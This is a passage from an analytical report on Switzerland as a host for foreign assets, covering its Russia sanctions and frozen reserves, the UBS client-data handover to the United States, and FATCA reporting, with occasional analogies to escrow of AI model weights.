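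Owners mostly lost on these terms. Dmitry Konov had resigned from his posts, including as chairman of the petrochemical group Sibur, but in September 2025 the court found that he was still a leading businessman in sectors that bring the Russian state substantial revenue (WorldECR, *Former Russian petrochem chief loses sanctions appeal in Swiss court*, 2025). In July 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a metals magnate's appeal on similar grounds (Federalna, *Švicarski Vrhovni sud odbacio žalbu ruskog metalurškog oligarha na sankcije*, 2026). The fertiliser billionaire Andrey Melnichenko told the Federal Administrative Court through his lawyer that he had repeatedly condemned the war, had lived outside Russia since 2005, and had been forced out of his home in St Moritz. The economics department replied that removing him from the sanctions list would violate Switzerland's responsibilities under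 international law (Swissinfo, *Russian billionaire Melnichenko appeals Swiss sanctions*), a surprising argument given that Switzerland had adopted the sanctions by choice.

Delisting by the EU was the route off the Swiss sanctions list that worked. When the EU removes someone, Switzerland must in principle do the same because the Swiss sanctions lose their legal basis, as an official explained in The Swiss Times' *Switzerland indirectly adopts EU case law on sanctions* (2024). The EU dropped the billionaires Alisher Usmanov and Mikhail Fridman on 22 September 2026 without giving a specific reason, and Switzerland followed on 5 November. The *Financial Times* had reported that France, under pressure from Azerbaijan, was lobbying for Usmanov's removal to free French citizens detained there. Azerbaijan denied exerting any pressure, according to The Insider's *Switzerland follows EU in lifting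 sanctions on billionaires Alisher Usmanov* (2026). If the *Financial Times* was right, a bargain that did not involve Switzerland determined when Usmanov regained access to his Swiss assets.

Switzerland does depart from the EU's lists, mostly to spare companies in other countries. In May 2026 it declined to list seven companies from one such country, according to EAER's *Ukraine* (2026), and Chambers identifies the companies it spared as Chinese. In November it left two Russians off its list and declined to tighten export controls on 14 foreign companies. It has also become slower to adopt EU sanctions than it was in 2022. The EU adopted its 19th package in October 2025, and Switzerland did not fully implement it until late February 2026. Switzerland also seems readier to make exceptions when they concern China.

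### Two sums that should stay apart

Sanctions in Switzerland cover two groups of Russian assets, which press reports often describe as a single frozen pool. The first belongs to listed people and companies. The second is the Russian central bank's reserves held by commercial banks in Switzerland. The ordinance forbids all transactions connected with managing these reserves, and officials call them "immobilised" instead of frozen. The figures below are in billions of Swiss francs.

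| Reported in | Assets of listed people and companies | Central bank reserves |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 7.5 | no figure yet |
| May 2023 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| April 2024 | 5.8 | 7.24 |
| April 2025 | 7.4 | 7.45 |
| November 2026 | 8.5 | 6.8 |

For the first year there was no official figure for the Russian central bank's reserves in Switzerland. The government made reporting them mandatory only in March 2023, and SECO's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland* (2023) announced the total in May. The government knew the total for frozen private assets much earlier. Swissinfo's *Swiss note another slight rise in frozen Russian funds* put it at CHF 7.5 billion in November 2022, up from 6.7 billion in July, and also counted 15 properties.

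The drop to 5.8 billion came mainly from falling asset values, not from Switzerland releasing the money. SECO's *Ukraine* (2024) broke down the change during 2023. SECO froze another 580 million francs and released 140 million that turned out not to meet the legal conditions. Removals from the EU list reduced the total by 150 million, additions to the list raised it by 50 million, and some assets gained 280 million in value. For the total to fall by 1.7 billion, the remaining assets must have lost about 2.3 billion. These were mostly securities connected with Russia, which the sanctions had made less valuable and which their owners could not sell as the price fell.

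The private total recovered in 2025 as Switzerland adopted more of the EU's listings, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Frozen Russian Asset Tally Jumps to $8.4 Billion* (2025). By November 2026 it had risen another 15 per cent. Kommersant's *Объем замороженных в Швейцарии российских активов превысил $10 млрд* (2026) reported that the head of SECO's sanctions unit attributed the latest rise to longer lists and to revaluations, especially of gold. The reserves fell nine per cent because of exchange rates, and no funds were released, according to Charter 97's *Швейцария заморозила российские активы на миллиарды долларов* (2026). That article also counts the reserves as part of the 8.5 billion, which must be a mistake, because the 8.5 billion is SECO's figure for listed people and companies, and SECO has always reported the reserves separately.

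### What Switzerland refused to do

By early 2023, several countries were discussing whether frozen Russian assets could pay for Ukraine's reconstruction. The Swiss government agrees that Russia owes Ukraine reparations, and it asked a working group of officials, led by the Federal Office of Justice, to examine the law. The group concluded that Switzerland may not expropriate private assets of lawful origin without compensation. Doing so would be inconsistent with the constitution and the prevailing legal order and would violate the country's international commitments, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council has received legal clarifications on frozen Russian assets* (2023). The government took note of the finding on 15 February 2023.

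The words "of lawful origin" matter because Switzerland does confiscate foreigners' property when it believes that the property was stolen. In the same month, the government began proceedings to confiscate more than 130 million francs from the entourage of Viktor Yanukovych, the former Ukrainian president. It used a separate law on illicit assets and stressed that the case had nothing to do with the Russia sanctions, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Over CHF 130 million from entourage of former Ukrainian President Yanukovych targeted*. A government that wanted a deposit of weights might likewise claim that they were of unlawful origin, for example because the depositor had built the model on a stolen one.

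The 2023 finding covered only private property. On the Russian state's reserves, the government said it was following the international discussion. It first faced a real choice in 2024, after the EU decided to use the interest the reserves earned, an expected 2.5 to 3 billion euros a year, and leave the reserves untouched. Ninety per cent was to go to a fund that supplies arms, among other things, and the rest to reconstruction. Switzerland did not join. According to Swissinfo's *EU releases €1.5B frozen assets to Ukraine*, SECO said that under Swiss law and the country's international obligations it could not generate "any extraordinary income" from the Russian central bank's funds. SECO did not mention neutrality, although a neutral state that passed on such income would be helping to pay for one side's weapons.

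Switzerland's refusal to give Ukraine the interest on Russian reserves did not cost Ukraine much. At the rate the EU expected to earn on its reserves of about 200 billion euros, the Swiss reserves would have yielded about 100 million francs a year. Still, Switzerland openly departed from EU policy, though it had otherwise followed the EU's sanctions almost entirely.

In 2025 the European Commission proposed going further by using up to 210 billion euros of immobilised reserves to back a loan to Ukraine, with Russia regaining access only after paying reparations. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland keeps tabs on EU's Russian funds debate*, SECO's position was that any internationally agreed approach had to comply fully with the rule of law and international law, preserve financial stability and avoid unintended consequences for future central bank operations. Belgium, where the securities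 depository Euroclear holds about 185 billion euros of the reserves, warned of legal and financial risks. In December the EU's leaders failed to agree on the plan and chose an ordinary loan of 90 billion euros instead. The reserves in Switzerland were still immobilised in November 2026.

Belgium and Switzerland were both cautious because countries that hold other people's assets as a business lose more than others do by letting someone take them. This is encouraging for a depositor, because the host's interest and its law both favor protecting the assets. But because the EU plan failed, Switzerland's position on the reserves is untested. It never had to refuse to confiscate them while the EU and the United States were both confiscating, and Swiss law on state property is less settled than the finding on private property.

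### The task force and the critics

Switzerland also stayed out of the international task force through which the G7 countries coordinate their search for Russian assets. According to Swissinfo's *Russia sanctions at heart of Swiss neutrality vote*, the G7 ambassadors sent the government a letter in 2023 complaining that it did too little to identify, trace and freeze assets hidden in Swiss banks. The American ambassador thought Switzerland could block another 50 to 100 billion francs. In April 2024 the lower house of parliament voted against joining. The justice minister, Beat Jans, argued that staying out would help Switzerland keep offering its "good offices" as an intermediary.

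The critics' best evidence is the gap between the Russian assets in Swiss banks and the amount frozen. In 2022 the Swiss Bankers Association said that banks held at least 150 billion francs of Russian assets, about twenty times what SECO had frozen. Yet on the day of the first freeze the finance minister, Ueli Maurer, called the links between the Swiss and Russian financial centres very small, and central bank data put Russian holdings in Switzerland at 10.4 billion francs in 2020. A requirement to report large Russian deposits later produced a figure of 46.1 billion. These figures measure different things, and most of the money belonged to people who were not on any sanctions list, so Switzerland had no legal ground to freeze it. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the banks hid sanctioned people's assets, though it more strongly suggests that the government did not know how much Russian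 money was in the country.

The Swiss campaign group Public Eye also criticises the enforcement. It says that SECO waits for others to report problems, and that its job of promoting the economy conflicts with its job of enforcing sanctions. It thinks that lawyers, trustees and wealth advisers, who often manage such assets, are supervised too little. SECO replies that it has the legal powers and resources it needs. Since 2024 it has had a special unit of about 15 investigators, and by August 2026 it had received some 850 reports of suspected violations and passed four cases to the federal prosecutors. For the lesser offences it dealt with itself, it almost always fined the company and not the employees, and never more than 5,000 francs. Fines that small are unlikely to worry a bank, but the prison sentences in the Embargo Act and the threat of foreign sanctions may do more to keep banks careful.

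Switzerland adopted almost all of the EU's sanctions, but enforced them less vigorously than its partners wanted and refused to let them join the search for Russian assets. That might reassure someone depositing AI weights there, but a great power that suspected the custodian of cheating would see it as a reason to demand inspections.

### Russia's response

Viola Amherd, then defence minister, said on the day of the decision that Switzerland was preparing for Russian retaliation through energy supplies, refugee flows or cyberattacks. Russia's formal response was milder. In early March 2022 it put Switzerland on its list of countries that had taken "unfriendly actions", which brought additional controls on business between the two countries.

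The diplomatic consequences were more serious. Switzerland often acts as a protecting power, looking after one state's interests in another when the two have broken off relations. In 2022 Ukraine agreed that Switzerland should represent it in Moscow, but Russia refused in August. A Russian foreign ministry spokesman said Switzerland was no longer neutral because it had joined the sanctions, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told Cassis much the same in New York that September. Cassis answered that Switzerland remained neutral because it took no part in the war militarily. Russia has not changed its position since, and its embassy has said that Switzerland lost its neutral status long ago by moving closer to the West.

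Switzerland nonetheless continued to host talks. In June 2024 it held a peace conference at the Bürgenstock resort, which Russia did not attend. Swiss sanctions allow listed people, including Putin and Lavrov, to enter the country to take part in peace negotiations. In February 2026 Russian, Ukrainian and American delegations negotiated in Geneva, although Russia denied that Switzerland was neutral.

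Russia could refuse Switzerland as a protecting power in August 2022 and still be willing to talk in Geneva, because talks require less trust. A delegation that comes to Geneva for two days takes its papers home and risks very little, whereas a protecting power acts on another state's behalf for years, and the receiving state has to accept it in that role. A custodian of weights would need more trust than either, because the depositor leaves something behind. Russia's willingness to talk is therefore poor evidence that a state in its position would deposit anything there, and its refusal is better evidence that it would not. However, Russia had an obvious interest in punishing Switzerland, and its statements about neutrality may reflect that more than what it would accept if it needed a neutral holder.

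Private owners can retaliate with claims against the state that froze their assets. Fridman is claiming about 16 billion dollars from Luxembourg over assets frozen there, according to The Insider. A host that freezes a valuable deposit should expect similar claims, and a frontier model could be worth more than Fridman's fortune.

### Access and title

Anyone depositing weights in Switzerland should assume that they could lose access within days, without notice or a hearing. In 2022 the full freeze came one weekend after the milder ordinance. Nothing suggests that software would be safer than money, since the freeze covers "economic resources" as well as funds, the Supreme Court has applied it to crypto-assets, and the Embargo Act expressly allows restrictions on technological exchange. The depositor can appeal a freeze and its government can protest, but on the evidence so far the freeze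 will last until the foreign authority that drew up the original list reverses its decision.

Ownership has proved much more durable. Switzerland has not taken lawfully acquired Russian assets from their owners in more than four years of war, although its closest partners have discussed confiscation for most of that time. The constitution protects private depositors from this, but a state depositor has much weaker protection, since it can rely only on the government's caution and the fact that Switzerland has not confiscated Russia's reserves.

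Ownership is the less useful of the two protections for an escrow of AI weights, because weights become outdated while they are frozen. The owner of frozen gold can wait, and the gold in Swiss vaults has gained value in the meantime. If Switzerland had frozen a deposit of weights in February 2022 and released it in November 2026, the beneficiary would have kept its legal rights but received a model older than ChatGPT.

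## How did the United States obtain client data from UBS?

In 2008 the United States demanded the names of Americans with secret accounts at UBS, Switzerland's largest bank. Swiss law forbade the bank to reveal them, but by the end of 2010 the United States had the files of thousands of clients. It obtained them after a threat against the bank, a lawsuit in Miami, an agreement between the two governments and a vote in the Swiss parliament.

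### Banking secrecy in 2008

*Urteil vom 15. Juli 2011* (Bundesgericht, 2011), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's judgment on the first transfer of UBS data, defines banking secrecy as the duty of banks and their staff to keep secret whatever they learn through their relationship with a client. The duty comes from the contract with the client and the client's right to privacy, and Article 47 of the 1934 Banking Act only punishes breaches. According to the court, banking secrecy is not a constitutional right of its own and does not always prevail over other interests. A bank may disclose information if the client agrees, if a law or treaty provides for it, or if the bank has stronger legitimate interests of its own.

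The relevant treaty for American taxes was the 1996 double taxation agreement. It provided for administrative assistance, in which one country's tax authority passes information to the other's, in cases of "tax fraud and the like". Under Swiss law, leaving income off a tax return is evasion, while actively deceiving the authorities, for instance with false documents, is fraud. Switzerland gave assistance for fraud but not for evasion, so an American who simply didn't declare a Zurich account had little reason to fear that Switzerland would report it.

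Clients suspected of fraud also had some protection. The Federal Tax Administration examined each foreign request and issued a decision, which the client could appeal to the Federal Administrative Court before any data left the country. The process was slow, which helped the clients, and the Americans eventually lost patience.

### A banker's plea and a summons without names

In 2000 UBS bought the American broker Paine Webber and signed an agreement with the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), to report the income of American clients who held American securities. To get around this agreement, UBS staff helped clients who wanted to stay hidden to open new accounts in the names of front men and sham companies, according to the Justice Department's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The department also alleged that Swiss bankers travelled to the United States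 about 3,800 times in 2004 alone to discuss their clients' accounts, and that staff used encrypted laptops to avoid detection.

The affair became public through Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS private banker and whistleblower. On 19 June 2008 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to defraud the IRS. He admitted helping an American property billionaire hide 200 million dollars and evade 7.2 million in tax, as Accounting Today reported. He also estimated that UBS managed about 20 billion dollars in undeclared American accounts. He was hoping for a mild sentence, but his estimate was not far from the 14.8 billion later given in a UBS document.

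The IRS knew from Birkenfeld roughly how much money there was, but not whose it was. It therefore used a "John Doe" summons, which describes a group of unidentified taxpayers and requires a bank to hand over records showing who belongs to it. In this case, the group was American taxpayers who had chosen to keep their UBS accounts in Switzerland hidden. A federal judge in Miami authorised the summons on 1 July 2008, a day after the government applied.

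If UBS obeyed the summons, its employees then risked prosecution in Switzerland. If it refused, it risked a court order and penalties in the United States, where it had more than a third of its staff. The Justice Department (2008) said it was working with the Swiss government but was ready to enforce the summons if cooperation failed.

### Eight months of administrative assistance

The fullest account of how the Swiss authorities responded is *Die Behörden unter dem Druck der Finanzkrise und der Herausgabe von UBS-Kundendaten* (2010), by parliament's control committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen. The committees held 60 hearings and had access to confidential government papers. The Swiss banking regulator, then the Federal Banking Commission, learned around the beginning of March 2008 that the Americans wanted client data and alerted the ministries at once. In April the Americans arrested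 Martin Liechti, who ran UBS's North American business, and held him for a long time as a witness.

A Swiss working group steered the Americans towards the 1996 treaty, and on 16 July the IRS filed a request for administrative assistance. The request named no clients but described a pattern of conduct. For a while the crisis seemed to ease.

The Federal Tax Administration was not equipped for the task. Its international division had averaged three requests a year worldwide. The new request covered several hundred cases, and at the end of August the IRS added 1,600 to 1,800 more. The tax administration issued its first decision on 17 October, and by the end of the year UBS had given it 348 files. The control committees blamed the finance ministry for failing to check the tax administration's staffing beforehand. They thought Switzerland could have created adequate conditions in 2008, because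 it did so in the summer of 2009.

The American Justice Department doubted early on that the treaty procedure would produce names quickly. On 10 November two Swiss ministers wrote to their American counterparts, promising serious cooperation under the treaty and pointing out how important UBS was to financial stability. They never received an answer, and the letter can only have confirmed how much Switzerland stood to lose. On 12 November a federal grand jury indicted Raoul Weil, one of the bank's most senior executives. On 8 December prosecutors told UBS that they would start proceedings to indict the bank itself unless client data arrived soon. A week later the Swiss finance minister telephoned the American attorney general and obtained a short extension.

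### Why a criminal charge would have been enough

An American indictment could have destroyed UBS even without a conviction. Once a bank faces criminal charges, other banks stop lending to it and clients withdraw their money. The bank then has to sell assets at poor prices and can quickly become insolvent. The Supreme Court noted that American prosecutors had charged six financial institutions since 1989 and that only one had survived. Six is a small sample, and some of these firms may already have been failing, but UBS was failing too.

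In October 2008 the Swiss government put six billion francs into UBS, and the Swiss National Bank agreed to take over up to 60 billion dollars of its bad assets. FINMA, the financial market regulator that replaced the Banking Commission in January 2009, wrote in *UBS client data* (2011) that there was no orderly way to wind UBS down at the time.

According to the Supreme Court, UBS owed a third of all debts on the Swiss interbank market, where banks lend to each other. The court said the bank's failure would have largely paralysed the payment system, affected more than three million accounts and some 128,000 banking relationships with small and medium-sized firms, and disrupted the wages of about a quarter of the workforce. The government had estimated the short-term cost at 15 to 30 per cent of annual economic output, or 75 to 150 billion francs.

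Nobody knows whether the Americans would have indicted UBS. Its collapse a few months after that of Lehman Brothers would have hurt the United States as well. Three client companies that challenged the handover argued in court, citing the control committees' report, that UBS had not expected an indictment and had even requested the Justice Department's threatening letter. However, the American central bank had repeatedly warned its Swiss counterpart that the matter was serious. The Swiss Supreme Court thought that one could only speculate about American intentions, and that it was enough that the Americans had seemed likely to carry out the threat.

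The threat to indict UBS did not have to be very credible to work. If an indictment had been certain to ruin the bank, even a one per cent chance of one would have meant an expected loss of about a billion francs. The Americans wanted the files of some 250 people, and a government that weighed that request against the possible loss had little reason to find out whether they were bluffing.

### 18 February 2009

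The Swiss authorities considered several ways to hand over the data. They could insist on the treaty procedure. UBS could release the files itself and plead necessity if a Swiss prosecutor charged its staff. The Federal Council could order the release under its constitutional emergency powers. The regulator could order it under Articles 25 and 26 of the Banking Act, which allow protective measures for a bank at risk of insolvency.

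The Federal Council chose to act through the regulator. On 19 December 2008 it asked the Banking Commission to take all measures necessary to prevent American action that would threaten the bank's existence. Two days later the commission reprimanded UBS for serious breaches of Swiss supervisory law and decided to order the release of client data if nothing else could avert an indictment. The control committees concluded that the government had completely evaded its responsibility without examining the legal position in depth. The government had also kept no proper minutes of its discussions about UBS, because the president of the Confederation had dispensed with them for reasons of confidentiality.

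In January 2009 the Justice Department made the immediate release of about 250 client files its central condition for a settlement. A lawyer advising the Swiss embassy in Washington warned on 12 February that releasing the files would expose Switzerland to strong pressure for further exceptions. On 17 February the department threatened to indict UBS immediately unless the data arrived.

The Federal Council argued over the matter the next day but kept to its December decision. In the afternoon FINMA ordered UBS to hand over 285 files on 255 clients and to black out the details of obviously uninvolved third parties where possible. An American judge approved the settlement, and that evening the files went to the American embassy. The Federal Administrative Court learned of the order from the press and immediately issued injunctions, but they came too late.

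Under the settlement, a deferred prosecution agreement, UBS admitted that it had helped clients defraud the United States of tax. It agreed to stop serving Americans with undeclared accounts and to pay 780 million dollars. Crook's *Swiss Bank settles U.S. tax charges, mounting U.S. pressure on Swiss bank* reports that 380 million of this was profit the bank had to give up and the rest reflected lost tax revenue. In return, the Justice Department suspended the prosecution for at least 18 months and promised to drop it if UBS met its obligations. The Justice Department reported that by November 2009 it had successfully prosecuted six clients whose details it had received through the agreement.

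FINMA maintains that outside pressure did not guide it, and told the control committees that only the matter at hand and its legal mandate determine its decisions (FINMA 2010). It also says that it released the data to avert an American criminal charge. Both statements can be true because FINMA's mandate is to protect creditors and the financial system, so anyone able to ruin a large bank could make the regulator act by threatening to do so. FINMA's formal independence from the government did not protect the clients against that kind of threat.

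### The suit for 52,000 accounts

The settlement with the Justice Department did not satisfy the IRS, which had made it known in late December that it would not join an overall settlement. At the end of January the finance minister told his colleagues that the IRS wanted the data of 19,000 clients. On 19 February, the day after the handover, the American government asked the court in Miami to enforce the summons for the data of as many as 52,000 clients. Of their secret accounts, about 20,000 held securities and 32,000 held cash, according to the Justice Department's *United States Asks Court to Enforce Summons for UBS Swiss Bank Account*.

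UBS still faced the threat of indictment after Switzerland handed over data on 255 clients. Under the settlement, if a court ordered UBS to comply with the summons and the bank refused, the Justice Department could treat the refusal as a breach and revive the criminal case. The summons was a demand two hundred times as large as the first.

This time the Swiss government resisted. It told the Miami court in April that Swiss law, and thus Swiss sovereignty, deserved respect. On 1 July it authorised the justice ministry to forbid UBS to hand over the information and, if necessary, to seize the bank's documents or restrict access to its computer systems. Such a ban, called a blocking order, would have let UBS tell the American judge that it could not comply. The government had the same power in February, and the Supreme Court later observed that a ban in place by then would have left FINMA no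 room for its emergency measure.

A blocking order does not protect a bank from punishment abroad, so neither side had much interest in testing it. On 12 July the American government and UBS, with Swiss support, asked the judge to suspend the case. Both governments signed an agreement on 19 August. The main terms appear in the Justice Department's *U.S. Discloses Terms of Agreement with Swiss Government Regarding UBS* and in the chronology of the Federal Office of Justice's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland on the request*:

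- The United States withdrew its court action and filed a new request for assistance under the 1996 treaty.
- Switzerland promised to process the request, which covered about 4,450 accounts, within a year.
- The summons itself stayed in effect, and the United States could resume enforcement if the results fell well short of expectations.
- Switzerland agreed to process requests about other banks if the facts were equivalent.

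Switzerland had reduced the demand from 52,000 accounts to 4,450 and brought it back into its own legal procedure, while the Justice Department said that it would receive "substantially all of the accounts of interest". The selection criteria suggest that both sides were right. An annex to the agreement, which the Financial Transparency Coalition reproduces, covered clients living in the United States whose undeclared accounts exceeded one million francs at any time between 2001 and 2008, if there was a reasonable suspicion of "tax fraud or the like". According to the Journal of Accountancy, a case also qualified as a "continued and serious tax offense" under criteria that included failing to provide a Form W-9 for at least three years. Taxpayers use that form to give a bank their American tax number.

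Switzerland did not publish the annex until 17 November, but the IRS offered reduced penalties only to people who came forward by 23 September. Clients therefore had to decide whether to confess before they could read the annex's criteria. Those who waited risked losing up to half the value of the account for each year they wilfully failed to report it. Some of the agreement's effect therefore came from clients who confessed, whose names Switzerland never had to supply.

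### What the Federal Administrative Court blocked

In January 2010 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against the authorities twice. On 5 January it held that FINMA's order of February 2009 had been unlawful. Three companies had brought the case, but the ruling could not recover their files, which had already gone to the Americans. The court found that the Banking Act did not allow FINMA to release client data outside the procedures parliament had created for that purpose. The Federal Council might have used its own emergency powers, but it had not done so and could not delegate them to a regulator.

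The second ruling, on 21 January, blocked the most important part of the August 2009 agreement. It concerned a single UBS client, as a test case for the category of continued and severe tax evasion. According to the Federal Administrative Court's *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010), the court held that the agreement was only a memorandum of understanding between governments, so it could not change the 1996 treaty. Under that treaty, the court found, "tax fraud and the like" required more than inactivity, and failing to submit a Form W-9 was mere inactivity even if large sums were involved. The Swiss authorities therefore could not hand over the client's data. The ruling covered only one of the agreement's four categories, and nobody could appeal it to the Supreme Court.

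The category was by far the largest. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA* (2010) estimated that the ruling excluded about 4,200 cases and left only about 250 in which Switzerland could provide information. The government accepted the ruling and cancelled 25 other decisions awaiting judgment. It also warned that the United States might resume its lawsuit.

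### How parliament reversed the result

The court had indicated that if parliament approved the agreement, it would become a treaty with the same status as the 1996 one and, as the newer and more specific of the two, would take precedence. The two governments signed an amending protocol on 31 March 2010 and applied it provisionally from that day, but the Swiss authorities could not yet send files in the blocked cases. Parliament approved the revised agreement on 17 June.

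On 15 July the Federal Administrative Court ruled against a woman who wanted to stop the release of her data. Hers was another test case, in the same category as the one a client had won in January. Article 190 of the Constitution obliges Swiss courts to apply international law, and *Swiss Court Upholds Release of UBS Client Data to U.S. Tax Authorities* (Swiss Federal Administrative Court, 2010) explains that they may not test a newer treaty against older federal laws or the Constitution. The court had to apply the agreement even if it violated the Constitution, federal laws or the European Convention on Human Rights. It added that the agreement met the Convention's conditions for limiting privacy anyway, because Switzerland's economic interests and its duty to keep its international commitments outweighed the client's interest in confidentiality.

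The tax administration finished examining the 4,450 cases on time. On 15 November 2010, after the last substantial delivery, the IRS withdrew the summons for good. In December 2015 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on another client's complaint and found that the transfer did not breach the Convention. Swissinfo's *Swiss ‘justified’ in giving UBS bank data to US* reports that the court, too, gave priority to Switzerland's economic interests.

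The Swiss courts had worked as they should, and their independence protected the clients for about five months. A ruling based on an ordinary treaty lasts only until the government and parliament agree on a new treaty, and both had a strong reason to agree quickly.

### What the Supreme Court decided in 2011

FINMA appealed against the ruling that its order had been unlawful, and on 15 July 2011 the Supreme Court found in its favour. But the court agreed with the clients on the main legal point, that the protective measures in the Banking Act are aimed at banks and do not allow a regulator to lift secrecy at the clients' expense. Otherwise, FINMA could bypass the treaty procedure, and the right to appeal that goes with it, whenever a bank was in trouble.

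The court then upheld the order on a different basis, the "general police clause". Kley and Seferovic (2011), in *Die Polizeigeneralklausel als notrechtliches Instrument gegen die Finanzkrise*, define it as the executive's written or unwritten power to protect public order by police measures. The clause can replace a missing law if a serious and immediate danger threatens fundamental interests, no ordinary means can avert it, and the measure is proportionate. The court had to interpret the clause generously in three respects. It counted financial stability among the protected interests. It held that the authorities could rely on the clause although they had known of the danger for months, which earlier rulings had tended to exclude. It also accepted that a regulator could use the clause, but only because FINMA had acted with the knowledge and approval of the Federal Council.

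To judge whether the order was proportionate, the court weighed the interests of 255 clients against the functioning of the financial system. It noted that some cases raised a reasonable suspicion of tax fraud committed with the help of UBS staff, and that the clients were not wholly uninvolved in the bank's scheme. The court upheld the order even though it found that FINMA's president, Eugen Haltiner, should have recused himself, because he had been a senior manager at UBS when the bank was dealing with the agreement it later broke.

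The judges reached this result in a public deliberation that nearly ended in deadlock, according to the newspaper Tages-Anzeiger (2011). It called the police clause an emergency bridge, proposed by the presiding judge to make the release lawful after the fact, and an elastic concept that permits a great deal when the situation is desperate enough. The criticism is fair, since the order itself had not relied on the clause. The court insisted that the case must remain an exception, justified by the threat to a bank on which the whole economy depended. But a foreign power can create such a threat, as the Americans had just done.

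### Did Switzerland only stop shielding crime?

Defenders of the Swiss authorities can argue that nobody who deserved protection lost it. UBS had admitted a fraud, and the Swiss regulator had found serious breaches of Swiss law. Banking secrecy had never covered tax fraud. It was not a promise of neutrality either, because the clients were hiding money from their own government and no war was involved. On this view, the affair shows that Switzerland will not protect criminals, and honest depositors can learn little from it.

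Many of the 255 clients whose data UBS handed over in February 2009 would probably have lost their secrecy anyway some months later. The control committees found that UBS staff had helped American clients set up offshore structures in about 300 cases, and the 1996 treaty already allowed assistance for this kind of active deception. In at least one pending case, the Federal Administrative Court had concluded that the treaty's conditions were met in principle. But the February handover denied the clients the chance to be heard first, and some of them might have won.

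It is much weaker for the clients covered by the August agreement. The government estimated that existing Swiss law allowed assistance in about 250 of the 4,450 cases. The other clients had probably cheated the American tax authority, but Switzerland had told foreigners for decades that it would not help pursue such conduct. It changed the rule after they had deposited their money and one of them had won in court. One can reply that nobody is entitled to have a law stay the same, and the Federal Administrative Court treated the rules on assistance as procedural law, which a state can change more freely than the definition of an offence. That answers the legal complaint, but it would not reassure a client choosing where to keep something.

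The control committees condemned both the conduct of UBS and the American approach, which they said showed a lack of respect for the Swiss legal order.

The argument about crime also leaves open whose definition of crime counts. Most of the 4,450 clients had broken American law in ways Switzerland did not regard as fraud, and after two years of pressure Switzerland adopted a rule under which it handed over their data. A great power can make almost any deposit unlawful under its own law, including AI weights that leave the country without a licence. Honest depositors would therefore need to know whether Switzerland would keep its own definition of crime if a powerful state threatened something Switzerland could not do without.

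## How did one bank's case become a general duty to report?

When the Swiss Supreme Court upheld the UBS handover in July 2011, it insisted that the case must remain an exception. The US Congress had already made that unlikely in March 2010 by passing the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), under which almost every foreign bank with American investments would have to report its American clients each year or lose part of its income. By the end of 2018 Switzerland was also sending account data to dozens of other governments.

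### How FATCA works

FATCA does not order foreign banks to do anything, so the United States does not need authority over them. It taxes payments instead. The law, part of the US *Internal Revenue Code*, tells anyone who pays American interest or dividends to a foreign bank to hold back 30 per cent unless the bank has agreed to report. The statute and the IRS's *FATCA information for foreign financial institutions and entities* set out the procedure:

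1. The bank registers on an IRS website, agrees to report and receives an identification number. The IRS publishes a list of approved banks every month, so an American payer can look a bank up before paying it.
2. The bank works out which accounts belong to Americans. It has to check all its account holders, including foreign companies in which an American owns more than ten per cent. It may leave out people whose deposits with it total 50,000 dollars or less.
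3. Once a year the bank reports each American account, with the client's name, address and tax number, the account number, the balance, and the sums paid in and out.
4. If the bank has not signed, payers deduct 30 per cent from what they owe it.

FATCA also covers cases where foreign law forbids a bank to report a client. The bank must ask the client to waive that protection, and must close the account if the client doesn't agree within a reasonable time. In 2008 UBS had faced punishment in either Switzerland or the United States whatever it did. FATCA's rule avoids that conflict without requiring the foreign state to change its law.

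Congress also made the law harder to avoid. Every bank in a corporate group has to comply, so a group cannot keep its American securities in one subsidiary and its secret clients in another. Banks that have signed must deduct 30 per cent from certain payments to banks that have not, which would make refusal more expensive as more banks signed. The IRS has repeatedly postponed the part of this rule that covers payments from foreign sources.

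### What refusal would cost

Suppose a Swiss bank holds ten billion dollars of American securities, nearly all of them for clients who are not American. Six billion is in bonds paying 4 per cent and four billion in shares paying 1.5 per cent, so the bank collects 240 million in interest and 60 million in dividends each year. If it refuses to sign, American payers withhold 30 per cent of this income, or 90 million. If the bank charges its clients 0.5 per cent a year to hold these securities, it earns 50 million, which is not enough to make up the clients' loss.

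Suppose it also has 300 American clients who keep 600 million dollars with it and pay 1 per cent in annual fees. Refusing would protect 6 million dollars of the bank's annual income but cost its clients 90 million, before any refunds they could claim. Those clients would probably leave rather than wait for refunds, because a nearby bank would have signed and could pay them in full.

Congress had intended an even harsher penalty. Under the definitions in the *Internal Revenue Code*, the 30 per cent tax also applies to the proceeds when a bank sells American shares or bonds. If the bank in the example sold two billion dollars' worth in a year, payers would withhold 600 million, even if the bank had sold at a loss. The IRS kept postponing this part and proposed dropping it in *Regulations Reducing Burden Under FATCA and Chapter 3* (2018), reasoning that the tax on interest and dividends was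 already a significant incentive to comply.

A bank that turned away every American client would still have had to satisfy the IRS that it had none. Only a bank willing to give up American securities could ignore FATCA altogether. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council adopts FATCA dispatch* stated that, with or without an agreement between the two governments, Swiss banks would have to apply FATCA to avoid being shut out of the American capital market.

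FATCA is a more reliable threat than the indictment UBS had feared, because nobody has to decide whether to carry it out. Payers just check whether a bank is on the list.

### Wegelin, a bank without foreign branches

Before FATCA took effect, some Swiss bankers believed that UBS had been vulnerable only because it had so much business in the United States. Wegelin, founded in 1741 and the oldest bank in Switzerland, had no branches abroad. In 2008 and 2009 its staff courted Americans leaving UBS by telling them that a bank without foreign offices was less exposed to American pressure. Senior managers approved, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Bank Pleads Guilty In Manhattan Federal Court To Conspiracy*, and by 2010 Wegelin held more than $1.2 billion for Americans who had not declared it.

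But Wegelin did have a correspondent account, which a bank keeps at another bank to make payments in a foreign country. The account was at UBS in Stamford, Connecticut. In February 2012 American prosecutors indicted Wegelin, the first foreign bank they had charged with helping Americans evade tax, and seized more than 16 million dollars from the account the same day, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Swiss Bank Indicted on U.S. Tax Charges*. Wegelin pleaded guilty in January 2013 and closed. It paid about 74 million dollars, including the seized money.

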